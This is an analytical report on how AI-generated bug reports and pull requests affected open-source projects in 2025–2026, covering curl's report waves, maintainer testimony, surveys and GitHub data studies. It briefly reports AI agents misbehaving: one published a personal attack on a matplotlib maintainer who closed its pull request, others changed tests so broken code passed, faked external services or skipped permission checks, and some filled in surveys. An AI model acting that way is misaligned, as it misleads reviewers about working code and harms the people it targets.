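The pause was a success for the maintainers. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they felt relieved within days and used the time to review waiting pull requests, write new code and take holidays. The queue of ordinary issues and pull requests grew, but the team had brought it back to normal by early August. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, because no company bought a support contract to get its reports handled in July. He could not yet say whether attackers had used the month to exploit flaws that nobody could report, though he would have been surprised if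 they had.

When the form reopened after a month's pause, the first new report arrived within half an hour, but only seven came in that week, and the team confirmed one of them, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Everyone had expected many more, because at the rate of May and June the pause would have held back more than thirty reports. The rest of August was also quiet. The team received one piece of old-fashioned slop that month and banned its sender.

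The missing reports are hard to explain. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, which had not paused, and the heavy flow of reports there had hardly slowed. Some people may have turned to those projects instead, forgotten about their findings, or held them back for longer. Reports to curl later picked up again, and by early September the team faced a long queue. *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* attributes most of it to one company, Aisle, which uses AI to search software for flaws.

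One company's schedule could thus determine whether curl received few or many reports in a given month. Reports that arrive in batches also wait longer than the simple queue model predicts, even if the yearly total is the same.

### The October wave

Stenberg cleared the inbox in the second week of September, with thirteen vulnerabilities confirmed. More reports then arrived, and by 18 September there were twenty. The team shortened the release cycle by two weeks to get the fixes to users sooner. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one flaw in particular had prompted the decision. It was rated HIGH, the second highest of curl's four severity levels, and the project had published only two others at that level since 2021.

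curl released the fixes on 14 October, together with 24 CVEs. In the worst case, an attacker could have used the HIGH flaw to run code of their own on a victim's machine, although, as *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* puts it, that would take a long series of bad luck. Anthropic had found and reported it. After the Mythos scan in May, Stenberg had called the excitement about that model primarily marketing, and on what the scan had found in curl this was fair. Five months later the same company had supplied the project's most serious flaw in three years.

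Another 160 findings that Aisle had sent curl in September caused far less trouble. The company had labelled them as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, explained them well and attached patches to many. According to *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, the team agreed that most were genuine and chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline. An Aisle employee had also become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year. The team must investigate any claimed vulnerability at once, so a report's label can affect the team's workload as much as its contents do.

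Two days after the release, the team had confirmed five more vulnerabilities. Stenberg set out to catch up with the backlog the following Saturday, but about ten new reports arrived per day that weekend and in the days after. By 24 October, thirteen confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release.

Pull requests were becoming a burden as well. In January, Stenberg had written that curl did not have this problem, because about 200 automatic CI jobs check each change before a human needs to look at it. In the autumn, the number of pull requests made with AI rose steeply. Their quality varied, and many contributors pasted in long machine-written explanations. Stenberg suspected they did this because they did not understand the changes themselves. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* announces a limit of two open pull requests per contributor, with or without AI, so that people finish one change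 properly before they send more.

### Handling minor flaws in public

The October wave also led to the largest change in how curl handles vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a LOW or MEDIUM severity flaw has to report it in the public GitHub issue tracker. Only HIGH and CRITICAL flaws still go privately through HackerOne. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), more than 90% of the reports of recent years fell below HIGH, so the rule makes nearly all of the work public.

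Stenberg said bluntly that the team did this to survive. He hoped that with public handling, more people would help judge the claims, write the advisories and check the fixes, though he did not expect any single report to take less work. The team also had a technical reason. Whenever curl published a set of fixes, researchers used AI models to look for gaps in them or similar mistakes nearby. If researchers do this while a fix is still in progress, the team can correct the fix before the release.

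Each report first gets a label marking it for assessment, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. The maintainers then replace the label with LOW, MEDIUM or NONE, where NONE means an ordinary bug, and anyone may argue for a different verdict. They merge the fix as soon as it works. As before, the CVE goes into the public catalogue only on release day.

This arrangement gives attackers more time. Under the old procedure, a report stayed private until the release. Now an attacker can read it on the day someone files it, before a patch exists, and it often includes code that triggers the flaw. A flaw reported on the first day of the new rule would have been public for 44 days by the next planned release, on 9 December. During that time, security tools that rely on the CVE catalogue would not warn users about it.

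Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it, and he limited the rule to flaws that are "not terrible". He also thought it unlikely that anyone would post a severe flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate their findings. This reasoning is reasonable for individual flaws but less convincing when attackers combine several minor ones into a serious attack, a technique his October slides mention.

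The curl team discussed refusing minor reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl declined to issue a number for a real vulnerability, someone else would issue it, and the team would still have to deal with the consequences. The team could, however, be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools had begun to report strange sequences of options that no real application would use, and Stenberg announced that he would reject more such cases.

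People who object to AI on principle went further and advised Stenberg to ignore every report made with it. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replied that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so the advice amounted to closing the security programme. No law obliges the project to fix anything, but some of the maintainers earn their living from support contracts that promise a secure product. The HIGH-severity flaw, published eight days before the post, is good evidence for his position.

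By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. Fourteen people had contributed at least ten changes each, and five of them were newcomers. *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* attributes the growth partly to the public reports, because people who want to contribute can now find more problems to work on. Many of the contributors also used AI tools. But the growth had started before October, with a record 98 named contributors to the June release, so the rule on public reports cannot account for all of it. Volunteers' fixes also need review, and Stenberg was spending more time on that than before, but he considered it worthwhile because it enlarges the team.

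### Forty-five findings from one scanner

Impressed by the HIGH flaw, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for security problems. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. Stenberg turned them into public issues over several days, to soften the blow for the team. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

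| Verdict of the curl team | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of severity LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner did very well at finding bugs, since 41 of its 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, but its security judgments were correct only about one time in nine. The finding in the last row recommended a patch to correct code, and a maintainer who accepted it without studying it would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

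The team reached a first verdict on all 45 in under two weeks, but fixing took longer. Some of the patches that came with the findings were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the reported bugs were still open, a small part of a much wider backlog of AI-found flaws. The team had not yet looked at another 23 findings in the same delivery, which Anthropic had classed as ordinary bugs. The simple workload formula leaves out most of this work because it includes fixing time only for real vulnerabilities, and ordinary bugs outnumbered them by seven to one.

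Users had also never reported running into these problems. Fixing them does improve the program, and Stenberg had joined the scheme willingly. He thought someone else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one. But because most were trivial, he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later findings were no more serious.

### Comparing the figures

The scanner's 11% may not reflect a real decline from the spring's 15% to 16%, because the team had since raised its requirements for LOW. Findings that it might have accepted in April now counted as ordinary bugs. If the team had classed two of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities under the older standard, the rate would have been 15.6%. The 11% also comes from a single scanner's batch, while the spring figures cover a mixture of reports from many people.

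Counting the reports has become harder too. They used to arrive in one place, and most now go to GitHub alongside other issues. *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* mentions more than 50 reports since the change of rule, for example, without making clear whether the 45 from Anthropic are among them. The number of CVEs per release is easier to follow:

| Release in 2026 | Weeks since the previous one | CVEs | CVEs per week |
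|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 September | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 9 December (planned) | 8 | 19 | 2.4 |

The September figure is low partly because of the July pause. The fall after October could mean that the wave was easing, since only eight reports came in during the third week of November and the team confirmed none of them. It could equally reflect the stricter standard. Thirteen more LOW verdicts would have brought December up to October's rate, and the scanner's findings alone included 36 ordinary bugs. Over the whole year, the trend is clearly upward. In April Stenberg expected close to 50 CVEs for 2026, and in late May the project estimated 55. It had published 45 by 18 September, and the October and December releases would bring the total to about 88.

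The volume of reports curl received can't be generalised to other projects, as the comparison with Ruby, Node and Rails showed. There is better evidence that the shift from invented flaws to real ones happened elsewhere, because people from many other projects recognised it. curl had far more people to handle reports than most projects do, with a security team of seven at the start and a lead developer who works on it full time. A project with a single volunteer would reach its limit at a much lower volume, though it might also attract much less attention.

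The record is weakest on cause and effect, because curl never changed one thing while everything else stayed the same. The bounty ended when the platform changed and the tools were improving, and the public rule arrived together with a stricter standard for LOW. Most of the figures also come from Stenberg, who helps decide which reports count as real, though outsiders can check many of those decisions because the reports are public.

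On 5 December, while the team was preparing the release planned for the following Wednesday, OSS Scanner delivered another 25 findings, all rated LOW. *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* records that the team put off all work on them until after the release.

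## Testimony: what maintainers say in accounts, interviews and surveys

Few projects publish figures as detailed as curl's. For most others, the main evidence is what maintainers say in blog posts, mailing lists, interviews and surveys. These accounts are useful for learning what the work feels like and why people object to it. They are less reliable for judging how common the problems are, because overwhelmed people have more reason to write a post or answer a questionnaire than people who had an ordinary week.

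### Morale, duplicates and a personal attack

Maintainers of Godot, a free video game engine, find it "demoralizing" to review machine-generated pull requests, according to *When "Contributions" Become a Burden* (2026), a post by the software company Open Elements. The post says that dozens arrive each day, but this number is second-hand because the post relies on a PC Gamer article. The article's headline quotes a maintainer as saying "I don't know how long we can keep it up", and maintainers' own words are the best available evidence of their morale.

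Some mentors of new contributors have described why reviewing machine-generated work is discouraging. In emails collected for *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, one mentor recalled enjoying first pull requests even when they were full of mistakes, because the contributors were really trying to learn. Now reviewing felt like doing "free work for robots". Another said that a patch used to show what had confused its author and which design decisions had been hard, but that AI tools hide this. Teaching was part of what made unpaid reviewing worthwhile, and reviewers can lose that even if the number of pull requests stays the same.

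In 2026, many people were using AI tools to find the same bugs in the Linux kernel and reporting them to its private security mailing list. Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and said that handling these reports in private was "a waste of time for everybody involved". The private list made the duplication worse because people outside it could not see that someone had already reported a bug. The project therefore made such reports public, months before curl did something similar with its minor flaws. The kernel project still accepts code written with AI help, provided that a human signs off on it and takes legal responsibility, and that an "Assisted-by" line names the tool.

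In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it, and the agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Maintainers have always received angry replies from people whose work they rejected, but writing a long personal attack used to take someone's time and usually put that person's own reputation at risk. An agent can write one in minutes, and whoever runs the agent can stay anonymous. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but every rejection now carries some risk of such an attack, which the simple review threshold leaves out.

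### What developers mean when they complain about slop

Individual accounts like these stand out because they are unusual. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* looked for more ordinary complaints in 1,154 posts by developers. On 26 and 27 September 2025, the researchers searched the discussion site Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "AI slop". They sorted the posts from twelve Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News results into 15 categories, and a post could belong to several. Claude Code, an AI tool, proposed the labels, and one of the researchers checked them all and changed 234.

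The categories applied to 978 of the posts. The most common topic, in 256 posts, was the incentives and pressures that lead people to produce slop, such as employers who demand speed or online profiles that reward visible activity. Another 227 posts dealt with the limits of the tools and 226 with countermeasures, while 155 posts were sarcastic. One commenter compared AI to sending work offshore because the task gets done more cheaply, but supervising it and fixing the results takes more labour.

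Much of the discussion came from paid teams, where colleagues submit the slop and the reviewer can't close it. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A reviewer normally looks for what the author missed, but if the author never read the code, the reviewer is doing the author's job as well.

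Some of the failures developers described would also get past automatic checks. One agent changed the tests so that broken code passed. Another invented external services and then wrote imitations of them, so its code appeared to work with services that did not exist. In a third case, the proposed code skipped most of the checks on what a user was allowed to do.

Developers widely endorsed the rule that whoever submits code is responsible for it, whether or not they used AI. Some reviewers also refused pull requests of more than 500 lines, and some teams had authors walk a colleague through their changes.

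The search phrase biases the sample towards complaints, and the researchers excluded one Reddit thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts date from September 2025, when worthless reports were curl's main problem too, so they offer little evidence about the large number of accurate submissions that followed in 2026.

### Six themes, with the mentors' emails as the best source

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, published in July 2026 by Sadia Afroz and colleagues, takes its name from the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that it stops working for everyone. The researchers read 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads with 334 comments, and 119 emails from a list on which mentors from many open-source organisations coordinate. They marked relevant passages and grouped them into six themes:

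| Theme | Reddit | Blogs | Mentors' emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More submissions than reviewers can handle | 16 | 20 | 41 | 77 |
| Plausible but poor quality | 11 | 7 | 17 | 35 |
| Projects closing channels or restricting newcomers | 7 | 15 | 11 | 33 |
| Contributors who send something once and disappear | 8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Incentives such as bounties and online profiles | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
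| Exhausted maintainers and mentors | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |

The mentors' emails are the strongest of these sources. The researchers searched blogs and Reddit for terms such as "AI-generated pull requests" and "low-quality contributions", which were bound to turn up complaints about quantity and quality. In contrast, they read every message sent to the mailing list from 2022 to 2026. Its members were writing to one another about practical problems, with no public audience to persuade. However, the researchers counted passages rather than people, so one long argument can add several to a total.

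The emails also describe actions organisations had taken. One mentor wrote that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Another organisation had stopped assigning issues to newcomers. A third message mentioned several groups in the Python community taking the year off because of burnout. These reports are better evidence than statements that people feel tired, because each describes a decision that someone else could check.

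Mentors described newcomers' AI-generated screenshots of a user interface that did not exist. In another case, a newcomer filed a nonsensical AI-written issue and then an AI-written pull request to solve it, which "improved performance" by deleting large blocks of code. Mentors, who see the pull request but usually have to guess at the motive, barely mentioned incentives. People on Reddit and in blogs often blamed a tight job market in which a record of accepted contributions looks good on a résumé.

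Afroz and colleagues treated the themes as hypotheses and did not claim to know how common each problem was. They tested these hypotheses on the records of 294 repositories and found that merge rates had fallen most for one-time contributors.

### How the burden differs by project size

For the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), Sam Boysel and Anni Lai used a survey to find out how widely maintainers share these experiences. The foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, invited anyone who contributes to or maintains open-source software to take part, whether or not they use AI. The questionnaire, titled *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, took 15 to 20 minutes and was available in English, Chinese and Japanese. Everyone who finished it received a discount on a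 foundation course or exam.

A Linux Foundation survey had 234 respondents, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Among the maintainers, 59% said that contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI, as did 69% of those in large projects, defined as having more than 50 contributors. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that maintainers estimated, on average, that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop, or 31% in large projects. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter writes that 64% of maintainers in large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout was the top concern of these maintainers, while in smaller projects the top concern was still code quality.

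Large projects may not cope better than small ones, because not every contributor reviews. In the conventional projects that Ouf and colleagues studied, two people typically made half of the changes. Well-known projects also attract more strangers, because getting work accepted there earns more credit.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Even if the respondents had been a random sample and all 234 had answered the question, a figure like 59% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The margin would be wider for maintainers, who were only some of the respondents, and wider still for maintainers of large projects. The respondents also volunteered, and a margin of error doesn't account for who chose to take part. It helps that growth in submissions, the share of slop and complaints about slow reviews all point the same way, although the same people supplied all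 three answers.

Smaller projects are also affected. Geerling manages more than 300 projects, many of them far more obscure than curl or matplotlib, and writes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that slop pull requests have increased there too. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, quotes Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who worried most about maintainers handling false reports in isolation. If they don't know that AI-generated reports are common, they may spend a great deal of time on one before they realise what it is. Unlike a member of curl's seven-person security team, a lone maintainer has no teammates to ask.

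### Estimates that depend on guessing

The 25% figure is an average of maintainers' impressions, though headlines have often presented it as a count of pull requests. Those impressions depend on recognising AI-generated work. Developers in the forum posts named clues such as emojis in code comments, a comment on every step and very long explanations. One complained of a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it". About one in five contributors told the Linux Foundation that they never mention their use of AI.

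A maintainer's estimate of how many pull requests are AI slop can be roughly right even when many of the individual judgements are wrong, because missed slop and false alarms offset each other. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pull requests are slop, and a maintainer recognises 16 of them but also mistakes 8 of the other 80 for slop. The maintainer's estimate would be 24%, fairly close to the truth, but a third of the pull requests counted as slop would be mislabelled. If the maintainer closes pull requests based on such impressions, eight contributors won't get a fair review.

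Contributors described their own work more favorably. Six in ten said that they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before sending it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Their account and the maintainers' could both be accurate. If 5 of 100 contributors each send seven worthless pull requests and the other 95 each send one good one, 27% of all the pull requests are worthless. People who send worthless pull requests in bulk are also less likely to complete a 20-minute questionnaire about open-source development, and those who do complete it are less likely to admit what they send.

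People who use AI told the Linux Foundation that it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%, while most maintainers of large projects said that reviews had become longer. Both can be true, because a reviewer who needs 40% less time for each pull request can handle only about two thirds more of them, and beyond that the queue grows even with the tool. The length of a review also includes waiting and exchanges with the contributor, which reading the code faster does little to shorten. The savings are uneven too, with about one in five developers saying that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

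Hilary Carter, who leads research at the Linux Foundation, told TFiR, a technology news site, that AI agents had begun to submit survey responses and that the results were unusable. Human trolls used to do this to collect rewards. Researchers who run open surveys now have to judge which answers came from a person, much as maintainers have to judge pull requests. Afroz and colleagues discarded 107 of the 336 responses to their survey as invalid.

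### Maintainers who welcome AI contributions

In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that generative AI makes it easier to contribute. Those it helps include people who understand a bug but would struggle to write the fix in an unfamiliar programming language or explain it in English. But more than half of maintainers said that AI had not improved trust in their community, and more thought that newcomers now need extra mentoring than thought they need less. The same people have to do this mentoring and review the longer queue of contributions.

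Alex Gaynor, who works on widely used cryptography libraries for Python, describes getting poor pull requests that looked like the output of a weak language model and calls them a waste of time. Gaynor still does not care whether someone used a language model, only whether the result is good, even though a subtle mistake in cryptography can expose a great many users. Stenberg came to a similar position at curl, where AI-assisted reports had turned from a nuisance into the main source of real findings.

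How much AI use maintainers accept also depends on the project's purpose. In an interview with Afroz and colleagues, one maintainer of an educational project described the attitude there as "extremely lenient", because people come to learn. Maintainers of security software and other infrastructure were more cautious.

Many people in cloud software projects, too, seem willing to accept AI-assisted code if they know about it. In early survey results from CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, more than half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose AI assistance, and another 20% wanted disclosure in specific cases. Disclosure lets reviewers read AI-assisted code more carefully, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted to keep out all such code.

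Only about one in ten projects in the Linux Foundation survey prohibits AI-assisted contributions, while 35% have a formal policy that permits them (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). More than half have no finished policy. Without one, maintainers mostly either rely on contributors they know or read the code themselves, and about a quarter have no check.

Brian Proffitt of Red Hat wrote in the report's foreword that the results show neither a utopia nor an apocalypse. Red Hat sells open-source software and sponsored the survey, so it has an interest in a calm conclusion. But the figures support a mixed picture, and a sponsor that only wanted good news about AI would be unlikely to have publicised the share of slop.

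### What maintainers say they would do

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers for 45 to 60 minutes each to find out how projects were responding. They recruited the maintainers through their own contacts and people those contacts suggested. They avoided the term "AI-DDoS" in the interviews to avoid steering the answers. The last three interviews produced no new ideas. The researchers sorted the answers into 11 remedies and judged how much effort each would take.

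They then asked 229 practitioners how likely their projects were to adopt each one. They found these people through professional networks and by emailing maintainers and contributors of the 294 repositories. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Remedy | Likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automatic tests and checks | 73% | Low |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags unread | 71% | Low |
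| Have contributors show that they understand their change | 67% | Medium |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Have contributors explain their plans or get permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% | Medium |
| Flag risky submissions by signs such as account age | 58% | Medium |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
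| Require verified identity or an endorsement | 39% | High |
| Share triage among more people | 34% | High |

Effort explains most of the ranking. Fewer than half of the respondents support each of the four remedies that take a lot of effort, while more than half support each of the others. Overloaded people prefer what they can set up quickly. But the effort ratings come from the interviews, and nine of the 11 interviewees belonged to projects with more than 100 contributors. Tightening the automatic checks takes little work in a project that already has a good test suite, but a lone maintainer without one would have to write it first.

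Most of the popular remedies are also designed to deal with worthless work rather than too much good work. Sharing triage among more people is the only one of the 11 remedies that adds human reviewers, and it ranked last. Afroz and colleagues explain that it depends on finding people with the time, expertise and willingness to help, and these projects lack such people.

Projects that close submissions unread risk rejecting working code and turning away newcomers. One interviewee said, "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR." Large, unplanned rewrites are easy to identify from outside, but appearance is a poor guide to whether code works, and a nervous beginner may write as stiffly as a language model. Afroz and colleagues warn that projects which turn newcomers away will run short of reviewers later, which they call a "rigidity trap". Because newcomers take a long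 time to become maintainers, the shortage would not be visible at first, and a survey in 2026 cannot show whether it is developing. Asking contributors to show that they understand their changes had 67% support, which suggests that many respondents would rather test newcomers than shut them out.

Respondents were most divided over AI reviewers. While 48% were likely to use them as a first filter, 39% were unlikely to, including 23% who chose "very unlikely". One interviewee said that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs". Yet in the Linux Foundation survey, published three months later, three in four maintainers already used AI tools to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Many maintainers apparently accept AI help when they read a pull request themselves but do not want AI to decide which pull requests they read.

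More maintainers seem to favour disclosure rules than have written them. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 63% of respondents said their projects were likely to require disclosure. The Linux Foundation found that most policies on AI use ask for it, but only about a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted work. The two surveys reached different people, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a disclosure rule needs only a few lines in the contribution guidelines, and many projects whose maintainers favour one have probably not written it yet.

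## Repository data: how many submissions arrive and what becomes of them

GitHub keeps a public record of the pull requests and issues in the open-source projects it hosts, including who opened each one, when, and whether anyone merged or closed it. Researchers can use these records to check maintainers' accounts. But the records do not show how long a reviewer spent on a submission, and often do not show whether its author used AI.

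### Contributions to 294 projects, 2023 to 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* collects maintainers' complaints, then looks for signs of the same problems in GitHub's records. Its sample comes from a directory of projects that welcome newcomers, limited to those with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity) and steady activity since 2023. The 294 projects that met these criteria include Kubernetes, Elasticsearch and Grafana. Together they received 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from January 2023 to December 2025.

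AI tools were available to contributors everywhere, so the researchers had no group of projects without them to use as a comparison and compared 2025 with a forecast. They used a Bayesian structural time series model to estimate the usual weekly level and variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024, then to predict 2025 as if nothing had changed. The table shows how far the actual figures were from the prediction.

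| | Pull requests opened | Merge rate | Issues opened | Share of issues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.80% | −1.06% | −8.12% | −3.40% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% | −3.45% | −12.40% | −8.09% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | −18.18% | +4.00% (could be chance) | −10.30% |

These are relative changes. The 18.18% fall means that one-time contributors' merge rate was about nine percentage points below the forecast based on the earlier trend, which implies that maintainers merged roughly 41% of their pull requests instead of 50%.

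The review threshold predicts this pattern, although worse work from newcomers could also produce it. The study reports only combined figures for all 294 projects, so it can't test the model's other prediction, that newcomers fare worst in the most overloaded projects.

The average increase in work was small. The extra 6.8% comes to about 520 pull requests a week across all the projects, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of those 520, which adds up to about four extra pull requests per project over the whole year.

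Recurring contributors sent nearly all the rest. The study counts anyone who has sent a project at least two pull requests or issues as recurring, so these people are not necessarily trusted regulars. The group would include both a developer who has worked on the project for ten years and an account that opens 12 pull requests in under three hours, as one did at Apache DataFusion.

### How far to trust the forecast

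Without a comparison group, the estimated effect of AI includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. In the researchers' own example, Kibana, a tool that Elastic develops for displaying data, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Kibana alone would account for about a third of the 520 extra pull requests if its intake had otherwise stayed level, or about a fifth if it had otherwise grown by 20%, as it did the year before. Some of Kibana's growth may well come from Elastic's staff using AI, but it could also reflect hiring or a new way of dividing up the work.

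The cut-off date is also arbitrary. The researchers chose 1 January 2025 because complaints converged on that year, but AI coding tools spread gradually, so the 2023 and 2024 figures used as the model's baseline already include some of their effect. If most of the change came in the last months of 2025, averaging over the year also makes it look smaller.

The researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, when there should have been no effect. They found none for pull requests, which makes it less likely that the 6.8% is only ordinary growth. They did find one for issues, so something was already changing before 2025, and the 8.12% fall is poor evidence about AI's effect in either direction. The number of issues rebounded sharply towards the end of 2025. The researchers suspect that tools that scan code and write bug reports matured later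 than tools that write code.

The merge rates in the table do not fit together well. If the rate fell by 3.45% in one group and 18.18% in the other, the overall fall should lie between those figures, because the mix of the two groups hardly changed. Yet the published figure for all contributors is only 1.06%. The model forecast each measure separately, so the forecasts need not agree. Combining the two groups gives an overall fall of roughly 4%, which is still modest but almost four times the published figure.

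Recent submissions also had less time to reach an outcome. The researchers compiled their list of projects in March 2026, when an issue from early 2023 was three years old and one from December 2025 was only a few months old. Depending on how the study treated open issues, this could explain part of the steep fall in completed issues at the end of the period.

Finally, the researchers removed accounts with bot markers in their names because they wanted to study people. This excluded pull requests that some AI agents open from their own accounts, but kept those that developers submit under their own names after an agent has written the code. Total submissions therefore probably grew by more than 6.8%.

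### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin and colleagues' data extend seven months further, to the end of July 2026. Some maintainers rename or label the pull requests they consider slop, so the team searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in their titles or labels. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors.

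The first submission dated from July 2024, and for the next year there were at most five a month. The monthly count reached 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026. The counts for June and July were only slightly lower.

These pull requests were in only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and two repositories had about 42% of them. The AI model library transformers had 454, and click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five. Most contributors sent only one, although one person sent 52.

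A typical slop pull request is about the same size as any other. The median one added 33 lines and changed two files. Raskin and colleagues compare this to an older study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which the median was also two files. Two thirds of the slop pull requests were linked to an existing issue, as many projects ask. But maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 slop pull requests, compared with about 85% of those in the older study. They closed 97.9% of the slop pull requests without merging them, and the median time to closure was about six hours.

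Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed up front that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. If maintainers were right about most of the others, a disclosure rule that relies on honesty would miss most of the work it is meant to identify. Few authors (4.1%) protested when maintainers rejected or labelled their work. This is weak evidence that the labels were mostly accurate, since authors who never return to their pull requests won't protest either.

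The researchers read the discussions to find out why maintainers had closed or labelled each pull request. The table lists the most common reasons, and a pull request with several reasons appears in several rows.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 repositories | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
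| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| The change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| The fix did not work | 64 | 56 |

The paper's summary says that most of these pull requests were closed without explanation, but the paper's own count puts the share at about a quarter. More than three quarters of the unexplained cases came from the two largest repositories. The researchers suggest that maintainers who have already rejected many pull requests may stop writing explanations out of fatigue. They also mention other possibilities, such as a policy of not answering.

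Some of these reasons, such as a missing test or a breach of the contribution rules, are easy to check automatically. Others require knowledge of the project. For example, a program can't easily detect that a working change has no value, so a maintainer has to look at it.

The total of 1,786 is a lower bound on the number of slop pull requests in these repositories. The search finds a pull request only if someone labeled it with one of the expected words. It misses those that maintainers closed without a label or labeled "invalid" or "spam". Maintainers and authors also delete pull requests, and seven disappeared while the researchers were working on their data.

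A rough calculation suggests that the search missed a great deal. If the 10,000 repositories each received only ten pull requests a month, the 342 labelled ones from May would be about 0.3% of the total. For that share to be right, the average estimate of 25% in the Linux Foundation survey would have to be more than seventy times too high.

The missing cases also make the trend harder to interpret. "AI slop" became a popular phrase in 2025, so part of the rise may come from maintainers using the new term for something they already received. That probably does not explain the whole rise, because the phrase was already in wide use by September 2025, when the forum study found more than a thousand posts containing it, and the monthly count rose more than sixfold after that October.

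### Agent-authored pull requests up to August 2025

Researchers can also study AI contributions by looking for the marks that coding agents leave, regardless of what anyone thought of the work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Dozens of later studies build on this dataset.

AIDev identifies an agent by the account that opened the pull request or by the name of its branch, the separate line of work that holds the change. Copilot's branches, for example, start with "copilot/". Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, uses the same signs and adds signatures in the description, such as "Generated with Claude Code". These signs are easy to remove, and a developer who copies code from a chat window never leaves them. Farrag therefore warns that when agent and human pull requests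 are compared, the "human" group contains only those in which no agent was detected. If some of these are also AI-written, the comparison will understate the difference between human and AI-written work.

An agent-authored pull request usually comes from someone already involved in the project. Only 3.6% of those in AIDev belong to repositories with more than 100 stars, and many of the other repositories are probably people's own projects. Even in better-known repositories, insiders make heavy use of agents. Farrag examined reviewers' comments on agents' code and found that, for Cursor, 51% of the comments were on pull requests from someone who owned the repository or belonged to the project. The share was 43% for Claude Code and 38% for Codex. It was much lower for Copilot and Devin, which open pull requests from their own accounts.

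*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports merge rates for 7,156 pull requests from the better-known repositories. It includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had commented on.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
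| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

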